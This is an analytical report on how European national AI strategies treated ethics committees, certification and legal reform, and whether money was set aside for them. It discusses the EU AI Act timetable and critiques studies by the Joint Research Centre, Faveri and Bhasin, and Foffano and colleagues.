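# Ethical and legal frameworks in European national AI strategies and the resources given to them

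## What European governments were asked to do about trustworthy AI

A national AI strategy is an official government document that sets out a country's aims and measures for artificial intelligence as a whole. Finland published one of the first in Europe in 2017, and most European Union member states followed within a few years. Much of the content of these strategies concerns growth, including research money, computing power, training places and help for firms that want to adopt AI. Governments also promised AI that people could trust, which they proposed to achieve through an "ethical and legal framework", an EU phrase that covers guidelines, advisory bodies, certificates, laws and supervisors. It is easy to establish that a government made this promise but harder to establish whether money and staff followed, partly because of how the EU framed its request.

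### The request of 2018

The phrase goes back to *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 25 April 2018. In it, the Commission set three aims for the EU: to build up its technological and industrial capacity and get companies and public bodies to use AI; to prepare for social and economic change through education, retraining and adapted social protection; and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework", based on the Union's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

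For the first aim, the Commission estimated that public and private investment in AI research and development across the EU had come to €4–5 billion in the previous year. It wanted at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The second aim could draw on existing EU funds, including €2.3 billion for digital skills from the European Social Fund. For the third, the Commission listed mostly documents, with no funding figures: draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, guidance on how product liability law applies to new technology, and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules.

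That was not necessarily neglect, since guidelines cost little to write and the Commission was not yet planning much new law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was due to take effect a month later. The Commission said that self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks" and that it would review existing laws "if necessary". In one line, it encouraged each member state to have an AI strategy, "including on investment".

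The fuller request came on 7 December 2018, after half a year of meetings with the member states, Norway and Switzerland. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) "encouraged" all member states to have a strategy by mid-2019, "outlining investment levels and implementation measures". In a press release, the Commission used firmer wording, saying that they "should have" one. But the plan was an agreement without penalties, and it left the form, contents and governance of each strategy to each state. A government could meet the request with a few pages on AI in a wider digital programme. It could also give one total for AI without specifying how much, if any, would go to ethics and law.

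The plan's section on ethics and regulation assigns most of the work to the Commission. States were to contribute to a review of existing law and discuss regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can test new systems under supervision. The Commission would then encourage states to open sandboxes by the end of 2020, with a single contact point for companies. The section proposes no funding, although other sections do, such as €700 million for advanced digital skills and up to €1 billion for shared data. Nor did the Commission use the section to ask any state to found an ethics committee, start a certification programme or pay for a supervisor, so governments that promised these in their strategies went beyond the request.

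The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the paper that introduced the plan, lists five states that already had a strategy "with a dedicated budget": France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. The plan itself describes the same five only as having "targeted" strategies, so the word "budget" was used loosely at this point. The Commission and the states also committed to agreeing on common indicators during 2019, partly to measure how well the strategies were succeeding. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, later found that the coordination had limited effects.

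### From voluntary ethics to law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation on a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page defines trustworthy AI as lawful (respecting all applicable laws and regulations), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social setting. Most later strategies build on this definition.

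The experts left the lawful part largely to existing law and spelled out the rest in seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The experts added a voluntary list of questions to help developers and users of AI assess their own systems. The Commission planned to test the list in summer 2019, and the experts were to revise it in early 2020, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

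The Commission initially made its principles voluntary and gave itself one year to see whether companies would follow them or whether it had to regulate, according to *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, an Agence Europe news report from the time. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, a consultation document, which suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses. In April 2021 it proposed a regulation and presented a revised Coordinated Plan. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, added a chapter to the regulation on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The resulting AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

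Governments that wrote their strategies in 2018 or 2019 chose their own instruments when they could not yet count on an EU law on AI. Those that wrote or revised their strategies after April 2021 knew that a supervisory system was probably coming, and might reasonably have held back on national schemes that the new law could make redundant.

### What the AI Act regulates and who enforces it

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are allowed if they meet certain conditions. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I lists the product laws). Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring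 exams or judging whether someone should get a loan. The third level has transparency duties, such as marking artificially generated images. The lowest level, which covers all other systems, has no specific obligations.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and run a quality management system. Before sale or use, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can currently require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has approved for the task. Providers of other Annex III systems do the assessment themselves. For products, the assessment follows existing product law.

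Market surveillance authorities in each country are mainly responsible for enforcement, and can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. Each country also has a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026, it alone also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach involving these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

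The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources. In 2026, legislators added a similar sentence for the AI Office. It specifies no amount and makes the resources subject to the normal budget procedure.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and set the current timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

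| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Every state has at least one regulatory sandbox running, alone or with others |
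| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

One of the two main reasons legislators gave for moving the high-risk dates was that technical standards were late. A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into concrete steps, and the law presumes that a firm following it complies. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

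The second reason was "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities". This evidence about resources comes from an unusual source, because the national governments that were late helped write the text. It is also vague, since it names no state and gives no cause for the delays, which could have been a lack of money, slow parliaments or disputes between ministries.

The postponement did little to ease the states' own obligations. The general application date did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, and the chapter on national authorities had already applied for a year. The extra time was given to companies, although authorities that were late could use it too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Omnibus provided little besides this time. Raposo calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and holds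 that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

### What a committee, a certificate and a law can compel

Ethics committees, certification programmes and new laws differ greatly in what they can make people do, even though a strategy may mention them together.

An ethics committee's role is advisory. If it criticises a ministry's plan to score benefit claimants, for example, the ministry can still go ahead. The committee's influence depends on its reputation and on whether any rule obliges officials to consult it or reply to it.

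In a certification programme, an assessor checks whether a system or company meets stated criteria, and can refuse or withdraw the certificate. This gives the assessor power over companies that apply, but it affects other companies only if their customers or a public tender require the certificate.

A law binds even unwilling people, provided that somebody enforces it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can enter business premises, seal records, order a company to give access to its system and charge penalties for each day of delay. A conformity assessment by a notified body may involve similar experts and tests to voluntary certification, but a provider who needs the assessment may not sell the system without it.

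### Announced, budgeted, spent, operating

Any of these instruments can exist only on paper for years, so it helps to track each one through four stages. A measure is *announced* when a government states it in a text and *budgeted* when the government assigns it money or staff posts. The money is *spent* when it is paid out, and the measure is *operating* when it does the work it was set up to do.

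In an invented example, a government promises a data ethics council in its 2020 strategy but doesn't say how much money it will provide. The next state budget gives the justice ministry €900,000 and four posts for the council. By the end of 2022, the ministry has spent €300,000, mostly on a consultant's study and a website, and has filled one post. In 2024, the council publishes its first opinion, which unpaid professors wrote with help from an official on loan from another department.

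Judging by the strategy alone, the council had no funding, but the budget suggests it had a staff of four. The 2022 accounts suggest that the council failed, yet it produced an opinion, possibly a good one, two years later. Such discrepancies have ordinary causes. Strategies often leave sums to the yearly budget, a ministry can pay for a small body out of its general funds, and staff on loan appear in another body's figures.

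Reports that money was spent or posts were filled also call for caution. A ministry can spend its whole budget for a certification programme without issuing a certificate, and a fully staffed supervisor may have no engineer who can test a system. A strategy is therefore good evidence of what a government announced, and sometimes of what it meant to budget. Readers need accounts to establish what was spent, and opinions, certificates or inspection records to establish that a measure operated.

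## Ethics committees, certificates and laws announced in the strategies

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has produced the fullest record of what European governments announced. Its researchers reviewed the national AI strategies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 for AI Watch, a Commission project to monitor the Coordinated Plan. In the first two reviews, they sorted each country's measures into five policy areas: skills, research and business, networking, infrastructure, and regulation. "Regulation" covers ethical guidelines, changes to the law and technical standards, so it is a fair match for the "ethical and legal framework" of 2018.

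Van Roy (2020), in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, made the first count in February 2020, when 15 of today's 27 EU member states and the United Kingdom had published a strategy. Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues (2021), in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, counted 20 member states in June 2021. They wrote this second review with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The number had reached 23 by February 2022, according to Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues (2022), in *National Strategies on Artificial Intelligence*. Austria, Ireland and Italy had published strategies since the second review, while Belgium, Croatia, Greece and Romania were still working on theirs.

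The 2021 edition is the most useful on ethics and law because it has a chapter for each country as well as an overview, while the 2022 edition is organized only by theme.

### Ethics bodies of several kinds

Van Roy and colleagues write that "many" governments had set up AI ethics committees and councils by mid-2021, but they don't give a number or name the countries. These bodies made recommendations, monitored how people were using AI, and offered training and codes of conduct. In their summary, Van Roy and colleagues call them "ethics oversight bodies", but none of the tasks they describe involves a power to stop or fine anyone.

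In its strategy of January 2020, the government of Cyprus proposed a National Committee on Ethical and Reliable AI to monitor the use of AI continuously and recommend legal and ethical reforms, with the guidelines of the EU's expert group as a reference. A year and a half later, the committee was still only planned. Austria's transport ministry had set up a Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in August 2017, well before the country had a strategy. Its members, robotics and AI experts from research and industry, advised on the opportunities of AI as well as its problems, so it is an ethics committee only in a loose sense.

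Some governments preferred a centre or a forum. Czechia had launched an expert platform on the legal aspects of AI, and Hungary planned a knowledge centre to bring together experts on AI law and ethics. In Sweden, companies, universities and public authorities had jointly founded an AI Sustainability Centre for social and ethical questions. In Belgium, the Flemish government paid for a Knowledge Centre Data & Society, run mainly by university groups.

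The Belgian federal government's 2022 national plan proposed an advisory committee on the ethical use of AI in public services, according to the trade outlet ActuIA. Belgium set up a federal ethics committee for data and AI in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Malta's Technology Regulation Advisory Committee would instead advise on laws and regulation for AI, according to *Strategic pillars and enablers*, a page by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority.

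### Certificates and seals

Malta's government went furthest on certification, promising the world's first national AI certification programme in its strategy of October 2019. Companies and practitioners could apply to show that their systems were ethically aligned, transparent and socially responsible, and the criteria would build on Malta's own ethical framework. The MDIA's *Malta AI Strategy Action Points* page lists the programme as one of six legal and ethical measures, along with the ethical framework, the advisory committee and a regulatory sandbox. By June 2021, Van Roy and colleagues treated the certification framework as existing, though they don't report whether any company had earned a certificate.

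They also report that Denmark and Germany had adopted quality seals or labels, and that Czechia, Italy, Lithuania and Spain were considering them. Denmark's D-Seal is a voluntary label for companies that meet eight criteria on data governance, cybersecurity and AI. Jorge Ricart and colleagues note that a private organisation runs it with government support. The D-Seal applies to a company, whereas Malta's certificate applies to a particular AI system.

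A country described as "considering" certification might have planned very little. According to the 2022 review, Czechia's plans concerned certification for the cybersecurity of AI products, which is only a small part of what the EU's experts meant by trustworthy AI. Poland's government promised to support the mutual recognition of certification procedures for trustworthy AI, which is possible only if such procedures exist.

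Alongside the seals, Van Roy and colleagues mention the AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which are public lists of algorithms the two cities use. The table below leaves out both registers because no assessor has to approve a system before it is listed.

### Laws that permit and laws that restrain

Most governments were adopting new legal frameworks for AI by 2021, often for a single sector, according to Van Roy and colleagues. Their most common example is automated driving. Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Lithuania and Spain had adopted rules that let firms test automated vehicles on public roads. Belgium's royal decree of March 2018 allows such tests under restricted conditions.

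These rules mainly permit tests, though their conditions may well make the tests safer. They were intended to help an industry at least as much as to protect the public. The Czech government was open about this, and planned to identify the sectors where unsuitable law was holding back AI research and to audit the public and private sectors for legal barriers. A reader who sees "legal reform" in a list of measures for trustworthy AI would probably not expect it to have this purpose.

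Other reforms did put limits on the users of AI. In January 2021, a Danish law on data ethics took effect for the country's largest companies, with a guide to covering the subject in their annual reports. Finland and Portugal were preparing rules on automated decisions, partly to settle who is liable for them. Slovakia was drafting a law on data protection, access and disclosure. The Netherlands had legal provisions on automated decisions in law enforcement, but these came from an EU directive that other member states also had to implement, so many of them could have claimed the same reform.

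The table shows the 19 member states for which the reviews list at least one relevant measure. The year is that of the source. Entries for 2021 come from Van Roy and colleagues, and most of those for 2022 come from Jorge Ricart and colleagues. The exceptions are Belgium's planned committee, which ActuIA reported, and Malta's 2019 entries, which come from the MDIA. The overviews in the reviews give examples, not complete lists, so a dash is only weak evidence that a country had no such measure.

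| Member state | Ethics committee or similar body | Certificate or seal | Legal reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Existing: council on robotics and AI (2021) | – | Existing: road tests of automated vehicles (2021) |
| Belgium | Existing: Flemish knowledge centre (2021). Planned: committee on AI in public services (2022) | – | Existing: road tests (2021) |
| Bulgaria | – | – | Planned: framework for assessing AI risks (2021) |
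| Cyprus | Planned: national ethics committee (2021) | – | Planned: rules on data access and protection (2021) |
| Czechia | Existing: expert platform on AI law (2021) | Planned: under consideration (2021) | Existing: road tests. Planned: search for legal barriers (2021) |
| Denmark | – | Existing: company seal (2021) | Existing: data ethics law for the largest companies (2021) |
| Estonia | – | – | Planned: binding rules on data quality (2022) |
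| Finland | – | – | Planned: rules on automated decisions (2021) |
| Germany | – | Existing: quality seal (2021) | Existing: road tests (2021) |
| Hungary | Planned: centre for AI law and ethics (2021) | – | – |
| Italy | – | Planned: under consideration (2021) | Existing: scheme for supervised experiments (2021) |
| Lithuania | – | Planned: under consideration (2021) | Existing: road tests (2021) |
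| Malta | Planned: advisory committee on technology regulation (2019) | Existing: certification framework (2021) | Planned: regulatory sandbox (2019) |
| Netherlands | – | – | Existing: automated decisions in law enforcement (2021) |
| Poland | – | Planned: mutual recognition of certificates (2022) | Planned: task force for changing regulations (2022) |
| Portugal | – | – | Planned: rules on automated decisions (2021) |
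| Slovakia | – | – | Planned: act on data (2021) |
| Spain | – | Planned: under consideration (2021) | Existing: road tests (2021) |
| Sweden | Existing: AI Sustainability Centre (2021) | – | – |

The table lists an existing legal reform for nine countries, but in seven of them it is a rule or scheme that lets firms test something. The existing bodies in the first column are a council, two centres and a platform. Other countries may have had ethics committees in the ordinary sense, as the word "many" suggests, but the reviewers probably counted generously.

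### Waiting for Brussels

Governments that published their strategies later said less about instruments of their own. Jorge Ricart and colleagues' section on policies to ensure trust in AI is nearly all about technical standards. They report that all countries were waiting for the standards policy that would come out of the AI Act, and that Czechia, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain explicitly acknowledged this. This fits the suspicion that the proposed Act led governments to hold back, at least on standards. It is weaker evidence that they held back on committees, which the Act would not have made redundant.

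The strategies from the second half of 2021 differ in how they treat trust and ethics. Ireland's government made public trust the first of its three pillars and promised an AI Ambassador to lead a national conversation about AI. The Austrian government wanted AI to respect fundamental rights "in line with the upcoming European legal framework". Italy's strategy listed trustworthy AI among its six objectives, but its 24 planned initiatives fall under talent and skills, research, and applications. In France's second strategy, trustworthy AI is mainly an industrial goal. The government wanted the country to lead in it and to strengthen French industry by using it in critical systems.

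Malta's government, whose 2019 strategy was specific, published a new draft strategy in November 2025. It contains 83 measures under three pillars: data and infrastructure, the use of AI in business, and financial support for AI technology, according to the Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2026 Artificial Intelligence Malta* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Ethics and law no longer have their own heading at that level. The Government of Malta (2025) instead presents them as five principles underlying the whole strategy, including privacy, safety and human oversight. The AI Act by then covered much of what Malta had once wanted to do alone, so the change is not necessarily a retreat. The government also reported in late 2025 that it had carried out 80% of the old strategy's proposals.

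### Entries that governments checked themselves

That 80% is a government's assessment of its own work, and to some extent the same is true of the Joint Research Centre's reviews. For the 2021 edition, the researchers collected information from the national governments, AI Watch and the OECD, then sent their text to representatives of the member states, who commented on it and, after revisions, gave it "a formal validation". In 2022, the national contact points received the complete draft near the end of the work and could comment on the analysis and the tables.

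Governments also supply entries for the OECD's policy database. *AI Certification Programme* (2025), added by Malta's national contact point, describes the programme as a set of guidance notes for companies that approach the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) about registration or certification.

Involving governments is useful because a researcher at the Centre in Seville can easily misread a Hungarian decree or miss a Lithuanian one, and an official in the responsible ministry can correct the mistake. A government's own confirmation is also about the best evidence of what it announced.

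It is much less reliable on whether a measure exists and works. The official who checks the entry often belongs to the ministry that made the promise, and has little reason to point out that a committee has stopped meeting or that nobody has taken up a seal. Officials do sometimes let unflattering facts through. The Danish chapter of 2021, for example, mentions that the government had cut the strategy's budget. But the reviewers didn't visit the committees or ask for their minutes, so "existing" in the table means that a government accepted that description of the measure.

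Validation also failed to catch some plain errors. The 2020 edition dates Sweden's strategy to May 2019, although the Commission had already listed it as existing in December 2018. The 2021 edition dates it to May 2018. In the 2022 edition, a table on skills lists the STAP training scheme under both the Netherlands, where it belongs, and Norway, in much the same words. In that edition's summary, Jorge Ricart and colleagues say that half of the countries had developed or were drafting national standardisation processes, but in the body they count 24 of the 29 covered. The 24 include the Netherlands, whose entry consists of a promise to align with the EU's proposal.

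These mistakes suggest that officials read the drafts quickly, or looked mostly at their own country's good news. None of the mistakes concerns an ethics committee, but the entries on ethics probably contain some too.

### Counting ethics in 74 strategies

Other researchers have compared the strategies by coding them, which means marking each text for the ideas that occur in it. Earlier studies looked at common themes in some 30 strategies, for example, or at the public values behind the use of AI in government. The widest recent study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), examines whether strategies around the world are becoming more alike.

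A search of a list of 205 states found 95 with a national AI strategy. Only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered the whole country counted, which ruled out digital programmes with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector. Texts that were unobtainable or not in English were then excluded, and updated strategies were counted as additional ones. The final sample comprised 74 national strategies and the regional strategies of the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

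Faveri and Bhasin read all of these once to find recurring ideas, which they turned into a codebook with three parts: goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (the values it promises to respect). Each part contains broad codes, most of which have specific codes under them. On a second reading, they copied every passage that matched a code into a spreadsheet. They gave each strategy a 1 for every code they found in it and a 0 for the rest, then added up the results by year of publication.

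| Code | Part of the codebook | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Focus on legislative and regulatory efforts | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
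| Public consultations | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights and freedoms | Goal | 23 |

Nearly every government endorsed ethical AI, but well under half focused on law and regulation as a way to achieve it. Faveri and Bhasin see a gap between ethical language and the commitments needed to put it into practice. They warn of "ethics washing", where a government adopts the language without acting on it and loses public trust as a result.

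The gap is probably real, but part of it comes from the codebook. "Ethical AI use" is a broad code that contains ten specific codes, from privacy and transparency to reliability. "Focused on legislative and regulatory efforts" is a single specific code, one of two under a broad code for adopting a regulatory framework. The other covers standards, certification and "other softer approaches", so a government that relied on a certification programme, as Malta's did, could match the softer code and miss the legislative one. A broad code is easier to match than a narrow one, so the gap between 68 and 30 would look smaller if both codes were equally broad.

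### How EU states compare with the EU

Faveri and Bhasin also compared the member states' strategies with the EU's, for which they cite the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025. They found close agreement on economic aims, such as global leadership and better skills, and the closest agreement on principles, where both the Commission and member states emphasise regulatory frameworks and ethical governance. They give the example of France, whose government called for assessments of discriminatory effects and for clear regulatory guidance.

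The main difference is that the Commission prioritises diversity and inclusion, while many governments play them down. The paper calls this a divergence on "human-centric values". That seems too broad, because it also found that member states mention human rights as a goal more often than the Commission does.

The agreement is also hard to interpret. Most member states published their first strategy between 2018 and 2021, so they can't have copied it from a 2025 plan. They could have followed earlier EU papers, such as the Coordinated Plan or the expert guidelines. The member states may equally have influenced the EU, since they helped write the Coordinated Plan. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that their method shows what became similar and when, but not why.

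### What a 1 or a 0 leaves out

Each code is marked only as present or absent, so a sentence on privacy in a list of values counts as much as a chapter with a responsible ministry, a deadline and a budget. Spain's 2024 strategy was marked for research support partly on the basis of a passage that refers only to training grants for AI and digital technologies. Cyprus's plan for a standing ethics committee would be coded 1 under ethical AI use, but so would a bare promise to "respect ethics". The codebook has no code for ethics committees and combines certification with standard-setting, so the totals cannot be used to check the Joint Research Centre's "many".

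The scores also depend on judgement, since two readers might disagree about whether a passage amounts to a *focus* on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin kept the passages on which they based their decisions, which is good practice, but they report no test of how far two coders agreed.

A 0 can be as misleading as a 1. A study of strategies can miss Denmark's data ethics law because it is separate from the country's AI strategy. An EU government may also have a low count because it left legislation to the AI Act, not because it lacked interest. The wording of a strategy can raise a suspicion of ethics washing but can't confirm or rule it out, because that depends on what the government did afterwards.

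The restriction to English matters more in Europe than one would expect from the worldwide total. In their appendix, Faveri and Bhasin mark the strategies of seven member states (Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Romania and Slovenia) as being in another language and those of Croatia and Latvia as inaccessible. If all nine were excluded, the comparison with the EU's strategy lacks a third of the member states, mostly smaller ones in central and south-eastern Europe.

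It is not certain that all of them did. The paper reports excluding 11 strategies for their language, but its appendix marks 20 worldwide, so some may have been coded in translation. English versions were available in some cases, including Bulgaria's strategy, for which Van Roy and colleagues had pointed to one in 2021. If all 20 were excluded, the missing texts include several with fairly concrete plans for ethics and law, such as Cyprus's ethics committee, Bulgaria's framework for assessing risks and Czechia's search for legal barriers.

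## A 2022 study of the budgets stated in fifteen strategies

A count of endorsements can't show whether a government intends to fund what it endorses. In *Investing in AI for social good*, Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) collected the sums stated in 15 national strategies and asked how far the spending would serve "AI for social good", a broad term that includes helpful uses of AI, ethical principles and public policy. They found no sums for ethics committees or certification, which were only part of the question.

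The researchers worked in Venice, York and Barcelona and ran an observatory on AI and society for AI4EU, a project with EU research funding. A shorter workshop paper, *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020), had already presented the same counts and result. All 15 strategies date from 2017 to 2019, so the study covers what governments wrote before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

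### How the researchers selected texts and sums

Between May and August 2020, the researchers reviewed the strategies then available. AI Watch listed 22 countries with at least a final draft, or 23 according to the workshop paper. The researchers kept official texts from EU member states that were available in English. This left Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. The texts range from Sweden's 12 pages to France's 154.

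They also meant to exclude drafts and "action plans", but evidently didn't judge by title, since they included the Dutch text, which is called a strategic action plan, and the Slovak one, which is an action plan for digital transformation in general.

Within each text, a passage counted as an investment if it met three rules:

- It stated a clear sum of money.
- The country itself was making the investment.
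- The money was for the year of publication or later.

Two researchers read all the strategies separately. Each copied out the passages that met the rules and coded them by what the money was for. They then compared their lists, discussed the codes that only one of them had used, and dropped five that broke the rules, for example because the EU was paying. After merging similar codes, they had 49 passages under 18 "first-order" codes, which they grouped into eight broader categories. They don't report how often they agreed before the discussion.

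This approach, known as grounded theory, takes its categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. A subject without any money therefore can't become a category, so the results contain no row showing zero for ethics and law. The researchers arrived at that figure by comparing their categories with five policy areas they had drawn from the Commission's papers. One of these areas, "governance mechanisms", covers ethics guidelines, legal frameworks and systems for monitoring AI's effects on society.

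### Where the stated money would go

Eleven of the 15 strategies contained at least one investment. Those of Czechia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovakia contained none. All four date from 2019, after the Coordinated Plan had encouraged governments to outline their investment levels.

| Category | Investments | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 12 | Netherlands (7), Denmark (2), Finland, France, Malta | €25 million a year for Dutch vocational education projects |
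| National fund | 11 | Belgium (3), Denmark (3), Finland, Germany, Malta, Netherlands, Spain | About €3 billion for the German strategy up to 2025 |
| Private | 8 | Denmark (3), Malta (2), Netherlands (2), Germany | €65 million for a Dutch start-up strategy |
| Innovation | 7 | Denmark (5), Belgium, Netherlands | €18 million for a Dutch supercomputer |
| Public | 5 | Denmark (2), Austria, Lithuania, Sweden | €6.5 million for Lithuanian academic research |
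| Cooperation | 3 | Denmark (2), Netherlands | €2.3 million for Dutch research on responsible AI |
| Society | 2 | Denmark, Netherlands | About €3 million for Dutch research on technology and work |
| International representation | 1 | Malta | €1 million a year to promote Malta as a technology hub |

Each passage about an investment counts as one entry, whatever the amount. Germany's €3 billion is one entry, and so is the DKK 5 million a year that Denmark set aside for initiatives by a working group on adult training. Denmark has 18 of the 49 entries, the Netherlands 13 and Germany two. Denmark and the Netherlands have so many mainly because their governments wrote detailed plans with many small sums, so the counts don't measure how much each country invested.

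Some of the money also appears more than once. All three Danish entries under "private" describe the same pool of DKK 20 million for AI companies, which comes up on three pages of the strategy. A Danish fund for digital welfare appears under both "society" and "public". The Belgian target of €1 billion by 2030 has two entries, and a Danish research allocation of DKK 295 million appears both as a total and as its two parts. Without these repeats, there are about 44 different investments.

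Foffano and colleagues are also inconsistent about education, the only one of the Commission's policy areas that they think attracted significant money. They count seven strategies with spending plans for it in their results but five in their discussion, and their table supports five. The workshop paper has the same table and gives seven countries in the results and four in the discussion.

### Five committees and a certificate

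According to Foffano and colleagues, the strategies of Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, Malta and Spain included plans for an ethics committee to supervise the use and development of AI. Malta's government also proposed its national certification programme. None of these plans included a quantified investment, and the researchers add that all lacked details about resources.

The texts from Luxembourg and Denmark support this. The Government of Luxembourg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an English text of the 2019 strategy, lists the committee as one of five "key actions" on ethics, privacy and security. The committee was to discuss the ethical use of technology and advise the government on risks and effects on society. The entry is one sentence long and states no budget, start date or number of staff. Denmark's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Ministry of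 Finance and the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, devotes two paragraphs to a Data Ethics Council, which the government promised to establish that year. It also states no budget for the council.

"Supervise" overstates the role of these two bodies, however. Denmark's council was to follow technological developments, make recommendations and support public debate, while Luxembourg's committee was to advise. A body with such tasks needs far less money than one that inspects AI systems, so a government might see no need to mention its funding in a strategy. This explanation is less convincing for a certification programme, which needs assessors.

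Foffano and colleagues think the omission matters because governments can't achieve trustworthy AI "without costs". In their view, an ethical and legal framework requires a long-term commitment and "huge resources", including experts in different fields, new business processes, audits and methods for assessing a system as a whole. They consider a stated budget a stronger commitment than an intention and a good indicator of whether a government is going beyond slogans.

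The researchers also contrast the money with the vocabulary of the strategies. The 15 texts contain 10,262 different words, and "public", "society", "education" and "services" are among the 30 most common, while the sums for socially useful purposes are few. This is the weakest part of their argument. The case for a gap between words and money has to rest on the sums, because a government paper on fisheries would probably use "public" and "services" often too, and the researchers themselves note that "use" and "new" are also in the top 30.

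### Money for ethics in the appendix

Foffano and colleagues include an appendix of the passages they coded, so readers can check their finding. At least two of the passages connect a sum of money with ethics.

The Belgian text mentions that the region of Flanders planned to spend €30 million a year on AI in companies, on strategic research and on "flanking measures such as education, outreach and ethics". The researchers put this under "national fund" because it is a single total for several purposes. The text gives no separate figure for ethics.

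Other sources are more precise. According to The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence*, the total at the launch was €32 million a year, including €5 million for training and ethics. The Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation's *The three parts more in detail* breaks this down further, listing €750,000 a year for ethical, legal and societal aspects. This money is a subsidy for the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, which drafts policy recommendations, writes guidelines for companies and surveys public trust in AI every year.

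That is only 2.3% of the Flemish plan, but it is a definite sum for a body with set tasks. The lack of a separate figure in the Belgian text therefore did not mean a lack of money in Flanders. The example is weaker evidence about the ethics committee in the Belgian text, because the Knowledge Centre is a different body and the region pays for it.

The Dutch passage concerns a €2.3 million call for research proposals on "explainable, socially aware and responsible AI". The Ministry of the Interior initiated the call, which had a deadline in November 2019. Foffano and colleagues counted it as cooperation because public organisations were to work together on the research.

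The researchers could reasonably have counted the Dutch call as money for trustworthy AI, because research of this kind produces the methods a supervisor needs to find out why a system rejected somebody's application. But the call would not pay for anyone to do the checking, and the zero is correct for governance as the researchers define it, meaning guidelines, laws and monitoring. Still, at least one of the 15 governments, the Dutch, put a figure on work towards responsible AI.

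Several other passages in the appendix break the study's own rules:

- Austria's only entry is €349.9 million for AI research between 2012 and 2017, although its strategy appeared in 2018.
- Spain's consists of almost €114 million in grants and loans that state bodies had already awarded.
- Sweden's is a donation of SEK 1 billion by a private foundation.
- One of the Dutch entries is an estimate that Dutch organisations could win €48 million a year from the EU.

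The researchers treated Luxembourg more strictly than Austria, Spain and Sweden. They left out about €62 million that its economy ministry had allocated to AI projects in 2018, a sum the Government of Luxembourg cites as proof of its financial commitment. If they had treated the other three countries the same way, the number of countries with a stated investment would have fallen from 11 to eight.

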